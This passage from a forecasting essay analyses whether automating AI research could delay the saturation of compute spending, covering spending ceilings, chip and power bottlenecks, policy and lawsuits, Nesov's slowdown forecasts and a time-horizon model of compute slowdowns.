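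Data centres can also avoid waiting for the grid by generating power with converted aircraft engines or fuel cells, according to Wallstreetcn's (2026) summary of Dylan Patel's views. Google has bought an energy company and put down deposits on turbines. But generating equipment can become a bottleneck, and some people have bought turbines to resell them at a profit.

Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, but many projects take far longer. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expects 30% to 50% of the data centre capacity planned for 2026 to slip to 2028. If chips stay scarce, their owners can send them to whichever sites are ready, so one late data centre doesn't necessarily leave chips idle, though widespread delays would.

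### Whether AI can shorten the wait

AI already helps to design chips. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Other researchers disputed how well it compared with existing methods. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs, simplified an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for a future AI chip.

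A faster chip design process could increase the supply of compute if it led to better chips, even though it doesn't make factories open sooner. A design that gets 10% more computing out of each wafer adds as much compute as 10% more wafers. That gain would arrive with the next generation of chips, which makes it the most plausible way for AI to increase the supply of compute before 2030.

The evidence for faster construction is weaker. Epoch AI suggested that AI could optimise project designs and that robots could speed up building, but called both ideas very speculative. Planning is also only part of the delay, because ASML's suppliers would still have to train specialists and TSMC's engineers would still have to get production running. If AI took six months off the preparation for a factory due to open in early 2032, the factory would not open until the second half of 2031.

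### Restrictions that visible automation could bring

Early gains from automating AI research can alarm voters as well as impress investors. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties in the November 2026 US elections campaigned on job losses and on utility bills that people blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, found that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Those local contests matter for compute because data centres usually need local permits.

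Local opposition may change where data centres are built more than it reduces the world's compute. Europe 2031 points out that the supply chain already makes chips at close to its maximum rate, regardless of where they are installed. If a county rejects a data centre, the chips meant for it can go to another site. But the large projects that Europe 2031 lists in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total only about 24 gigawatts, less than the world is adding in 2026. If much of the United States turned against data centres, there would not be enough sites elsewhere.

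National rules could reduce demand for chips directly. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, shortly before a data centre ordered in 2027 could open, so an investor has to consider that risk when placing the order. Transformer thought the elections had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

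Dylan Patel argued in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were already hurting their finances by holding back their best models. This let competitors catch up, he said, and limited how much the two could earn from each chip and how many more they could buy. The effect of a legal limit is harder to predict. It would make extra research compute less valuable, but if it slowed every laboratory equally, each model could earn money for longer before a rival overtook it. Laboratories might then be more profitable and still order fewer chips.

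Courts could also intervene. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). Opponents could use announcements about automated research in the same way, such as Anthropic telling investors that it plans to have AI improve AI.

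## How far the slowdown could be postponed

Even if early gains bring in more money and suppliers turn it into chips, saturation could still come when it would have come anyway, or sooner. The fifth premise, that it comes later, depends on how far spending can rise and how fast it gets there. For spending that grows at a steady rate:

years until the ceiling = log(ceiling ÷ current spending) ÷ log(yearly growth)

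### Ceilings as shares of world output

The starting point is TrendForce's forecast, reported by EconoTimes, that nine large cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and about 1.57 times as much in 2027. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output at $126.3 trillion in 2026, so the companies would spend about 0.76% of it that year.

| Spending ceiling per year | Share of 2026 world output | Years to reach it at 1.57-fold growth | Years to reach it if spending doubles yearly |
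|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 trillion | 2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| $6 trillion | 4.8% | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| $12 trillion | 9.5% | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| $24 trillion | 19% | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The two lower ceilings are based on investment booms in earlier general-purpose technologies, which usually peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP, according to Goldman Sachs figures in AskFuzz's *AI investment set to hit 1 trillion in 2026*. The $12 trillion ceiling is close to Davidson's cap of a tenth of world output. The highest ceiling, $24 trillion, is about what the planner in GATE would have invested in 2025. Investment that high is hard to imagine outside a model, since the world invests only about a quarter of its output in total, including housing and roads.

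Even $6 trillion may be too high a limit. Past booms reached 5% of GDP in single countries, but the table applies that share to the whole world. Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with about 3% of United States output, so 5% of that output would be roughly $1.7 trillion. If the nine companies' spending grew 1.57-fold a year, it would reach that level in a little over a year.

A ceiling that is a fixed share of output rises as the economy grows. On the IMF's projections, world output will grow by about 4.7% a year in dollars from 2027 to 2031, which would delay reaching the $6 trillion ceiling by about half a year.

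AI could raise the ceiling on spending further by making the world richer, but not by much this decade. In October 2026, the IMF modelled a scenario in which AI investment earns high returns. According to the Chinese newspaper report *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (中国证券报, 2026), world output in 2029 was 0.6% higher in that scenario than in the IMF's main forecast. Spending that grows 1.57-fold a year would reach a ceiling 0.6% higher only about five days later. To postpone saturation by a year or more, investors would have to put a larger share of output into AI.

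### When more enthusiasm brings the limit nearer

Spending has to double about 2.6 times to grow from $957 billion to $6 trillion. If it grows 1.57-fold a year, each doubling takes about 18 months. If exciting results persuade investors to double their spending every year but not to exceed $6 trillion, they will reach that ceiling in early 2029 instead of the second half of 2030.

If the ceiling rose from $6 trillion to about $16 trillion, or 13% of 2026 world output, the date of the slowdown would stay the same. Only a larger rise would postpone it. The same is true of physical limits, where faster spending delays saturation only if the supply of chips and power expands more than enough to offset the faster growth.

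Rising prices, a main reason for TrendForce's higher growth forecast for 2027, also bring spending to its ceiling sooner. If higher prices kept spending growth at 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold, spending would reach $6 trillion about seven months earlier, and the extra money would buy hardly any more chips.

Falling memory prices would postpone saturation. TrendForce forecasts that memory will take up 68% of capital expenditure in 2027. If so, halving memory prices would make the same equipment about a third cheaper. This would delay saturation by about 11 months, as much as a ceiling 1.5 times as high would. A research speedup of 1.35 gave the same delay in the earlier example, so new memory factories could, by lowering prices, postpone saturation as much as several years of faster research.

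### Three possible outcomes

Early gains from automated research could delay the slowdown, bring it on sooner but at a higher level of spending, or leave it unchanged. The table illustrates each outcome, assuming that chips improve 1.49-fold a year and that spending stays flat once it reaches the ceiling. The last two columns compare the compute that companies buy in a year with what they bought in 2026.

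| Outcome | Ceiling | Yearly growth of spending | Years until the ceiling | Compute bought in 2030 | Compute bought in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $6 trillion | 1.57× | 4.1 | 30× | 100× |
| Later slowdown | $12 trillion | 1.57× | 5.6 | 30× | 200× |
| Higher but earlier slowdown | $12 trillion | 2× | 3.6 | 62× | 200× |

If investors become willing to spend twice as much but build no faster, saturation comes 18 months later. If they also double their spending every year, saturation comes about five months earlier than with no change. Companies in this second case buy twice as much compute in 2030 as in the first, and the same amount in 2033. Anyone who wants the world to have more compute should therefore prefer the earlier slowdown, even though it counts against the fifth premise.

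Early gains from automating AI research might not postpone the slowdown at all. Investors may already have expected the gains, in which case good results wouldn't change their plans. Or they may offer more money for additional chips that manufacturers can't produce.

The table is based on the assumption that companies can buy whatever they can pay for, but there is a serious possibility that a physical limit will prevent this. In the previous section's forecasts, yearly additions to data centre capacity double from about 30 gigawatts in 2026 to 60 in 2030. With the usual improvement in performance per watt, companies would add about five times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026, far less than the 30-fold increase in the table.

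At $50 billion a gigawatt, those 60 gigawatts would cost about $3 trillion. If spending grew 1.57-fold a year, it would reach that amount around the start of 2029. Money beyond that would mostly raise prices, so investors' willingness to spend $12 trillion rather than $6 trillion would make little difference in 2030. A higher spending limit would matter in the 2030s if chipmakers had built more factories in response, but they would have to anticipate the demand years ahead.

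### What the forecasts of 2026 point to

In *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* (November 2025), the bank UBS projected that AI capital expenditure would reach $1.3 trillion by 2030, about 1% of world output. TrendForce now expects the nine cloud companies alone to spend more than that in 2027. The two totals don't cover exactly the same things, but TrendForce's forecast puts spending about three years ahead of the UBS projection.

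Spending that arrives early shows that growth was faster than expected, but not that the ceiling on spending has risen. If the ceiling hasn't changed, spending is now closer to it. Forecasts for the end of the decade are better evidence of where the ceiling is, but they differ widely.

Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reports that analysts in August expected the big cloud companies' spending, on average, to rise from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to about 3% in 2027 and stay there until 2029. By comparison, telecoms investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and housing at 6.6% in 2005. Once its share of GDP levelled off, cloud companies' spending would grow only as fast as the economy, so saturation would come around 2027. S&P's projections imply a similarly early end to rapid growth. Both forecasts look like the earlier slowdown at a higher level of spending.

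But analysts have repeatedly been too cautious. The asset manager AllianceBernstein notes in *Proof Pending* that companies raised their spending plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026, and cites a technology chief executive who thinks spending could reach $4 trillion in 2030, or about 2.6% of that year's world output.

Even that would be a partial slowdown. To go from $957 billion to $4 trillion in four years, spending has to grow 1.43-fold a year, less than the 1.7-fold needed to keep compute purchases on trend. Purchases would grow about 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. AllianceBernstein expects growth in AI spending to keep falling until 2030, after a peak of 85% in 2024 and an estimated 76% in 2026. If it does, compute growth will decline over several years, possibly without a sharp saturation point.

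### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov based his forecast of a slowdown on the cost of a single company's training system. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 faster ones due at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The newer system would have about 160 times the computing power, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. Nesov estimated that the cost of a leading system was rising 2.35-fold a year and would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

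Without a transformative commercial success, he expected growth to fall after about 2029 to the rate at which chips get cheaper, which he put at 1.4-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that the fivefold yearly growth in training compute will slow substantially if large investments fail to earn revenue, and that progress will then depend more on better algorithms.

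Nesov also expected text to run short. He estimated that a model trained on a $140 billion system would ideally need about 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers might have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which he doubted would work well. A shortage would weaken the case for an even larger system, because investors would get less improvement for their money.

The replies to his post mostly accepted that compute growth would slow, but several disputed when and by how much:

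- One commenter expected AI progress to lag behind compute, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems. If compute slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.
- Another calculated growth from the supply of chips instead of from spending. Production growing 1.3-fold a year and efficiency growing 1.2-fold would give about 1.56-fold growth, somewhat above Nesov's 1.4.
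- Several discussed Nvidia's profit margins, which could shrink once buyers stop competing so hard for chips. Nesov answered that removing the avoidable margins would save less than three of the 22 years he thought it would take to repeat the growth of 2022 to 2028.
- One pointed out that flat chip sales could also mean flat budgets for chip research, so chips might stop improving as quickly.

Nesov partly agreed with the more optimistic replies. He accepted that the largest companies would keep growing after a crash, and he changed his estimate for the end of the long slowdown from about 2050 to 2045. He and the commenter who had started from chip supply agreed on growth of about 1.55-fold a year, roughly a third as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

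When a reader asked how much revenue would justify such investment, Nesov gave two reference points. A company that sells something mildly useful to everyone can expect revenue of about $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants do. AI that could do much of people's work would compete for a share of the tens of trillions of dollars the world spends on labor. The reader replied that forecasters should predict revenue and check their predictions each year, because investors can see what the last round of spending earned before they pay for the next.

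### His argument against the figures for 2026

Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $81 billion in October 2026 was close to Nesov's first reference point and still growing quickly. His pessimistic case, in which AI earns no more than an ordinary technology product, could soon be out of date. But that revenue is only about 0.06% of world output, far short of the transformative success that his $770 billion system would require.

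The compute contracts support Nesov more clearly. He assumed that a training system could cost as much as two years of a company's capital expenditure, so a $770 billion system would require about $385 billion a year. Anthropic's commitments average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. That is close to the $100 billion a year he thought a single company could sustain, and less than a third of the $385 billion needed to continue the old trend.

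His later forecasts describe a gentler slowdown. In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, he expects training compute to rise fairly quickly until 2029–2031. In 2025 he thought a single company might slowly reach 10 gigawatts during the 2030s, but *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (Nesov, 2026) assumes Anthropic will reach that size by the end of 2027. He now expects the compute for the initial training of a leading model to grow 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 and another 11-fold from 2028 to 2031. Growth would therefore slow from about 3.9-fold to 2.2-fold a year, but stay well above 1.4-fold until at least 2031.

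This is the best evidence that a well-argued forecast of saturation has already moved later. But he revised it because companies were building so much capacity, not because automation had helped research. His reason for expecting an eventual slowdown still holds. Fourfold growth in compute would eventually require capital spending to more than double every year, and Epoch AI thought this could continue only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

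Epoch AI also warned against expecting progress to stop in 2029, because compute would keep growing, though more slowly, and researchers could still find better methods with the compute they had.

### What a postponement is worth

The value of a later saturation point depends on how much slower AI would improve after it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using METR's time horizon. The horizon is the time people need for the software tasks that AI agents can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

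Their model has three steps:

1. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Algorithms improve faster when developers have more compute for experiments, and more slowly as good ideas become harder to find. When experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency soon grows at a rate proportional to it.
3. Developers keep the same balance between training and experiments, so both grow at the same rate as total research compute.

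The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of research compute. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, its exponential growth rate would halve, and the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported. They assumed that performance per dollar would keep improving as before and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–30 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

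| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. Milestones that AI would reach before 2028 are hardly delayed.

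The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much sooner later milestones would arrive if the slowdown were postponed. If research compute grows 2.5-fold a year before saturation and 1.49-fold a year after it, one extra year at the faster rate brings as much growth as 2.3 years at the slower one, so later milestones arrive about 1.3 years sooner. The 11-month postponement from a research speedup of 1.35 would therefore bring them forward by about 14 months, while a two-month postponement would bring them forward by less than three.

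### How far to trust the seven years

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If the theory is right, each 1% increase in compute should raise the horizon by the same percentage, whatever the family or the test.

A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in 30 data points, and 95% after the researchers corrected for models with an inefficient ratio of data to size. They did not consider this decisive, because the data covered only two model families and the gains from compute seemed to level off at the top. When they allowed for that levelling off, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Their main forecast may therefore understate the delays.

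The estimated delays may be too long because they rely on OpenAI's spending forecast from September 2025. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI expected its data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to at least 10 in 2027. If the company also spends more after 2028 than it had planned, the slowdown will be milder. Whitfill and colleagues described their scenario as primarily illustrative.

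The forecast depends most on the assumption that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. Under this assumption, adding researchers, human or AI, does not speed up progress, so software cannot produce a self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption was contestable and that their forecast would hold only until such an acceleration began.

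In another version of the model, progress also depends on the number of researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this version includes only human staff, and AI could make the supply of research labour grow much faster.

Their estimates imply how much AI labour would be needed to cancel a slowdown. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the horizon on its old trend. Hiring provides the 1.6-fold growth, so AI would have to multiply research labour by a further 4.2 or so every year. A one-time fourfold gain in researchers' productivity from AI, as Anthropic's staff reported, would offset about a year of the slowdown. A 1.55-fold gain, Redwood Research's guess, would offset less than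 four months.

If AI can keep improving its own methods without more compute, it could supply that growth in labour by itself. The seven-year delay could then nearly disappear, or AI could reach one-month tasks sooner than the old trend implies. A later saturation point would also matter much less.

A large research speedup is therefore hard to combine with a seven-year delay. In the main version of the model, AI researchers can't speed up research at all, so automation could attract investment only through the sale of tools or through investors' mistaken hopes. Where AI researchers can replace a lot of compute, investors have more reason to fund automation, but the extra chips bring later milestones forward by less. Redwood Research's formula lies between these extremes because it gives labour and compute roughly equal weight in research. On that view, postponing the slowdown would bring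 later milestones forward, but by less than 1.3 years for each year of postponement.
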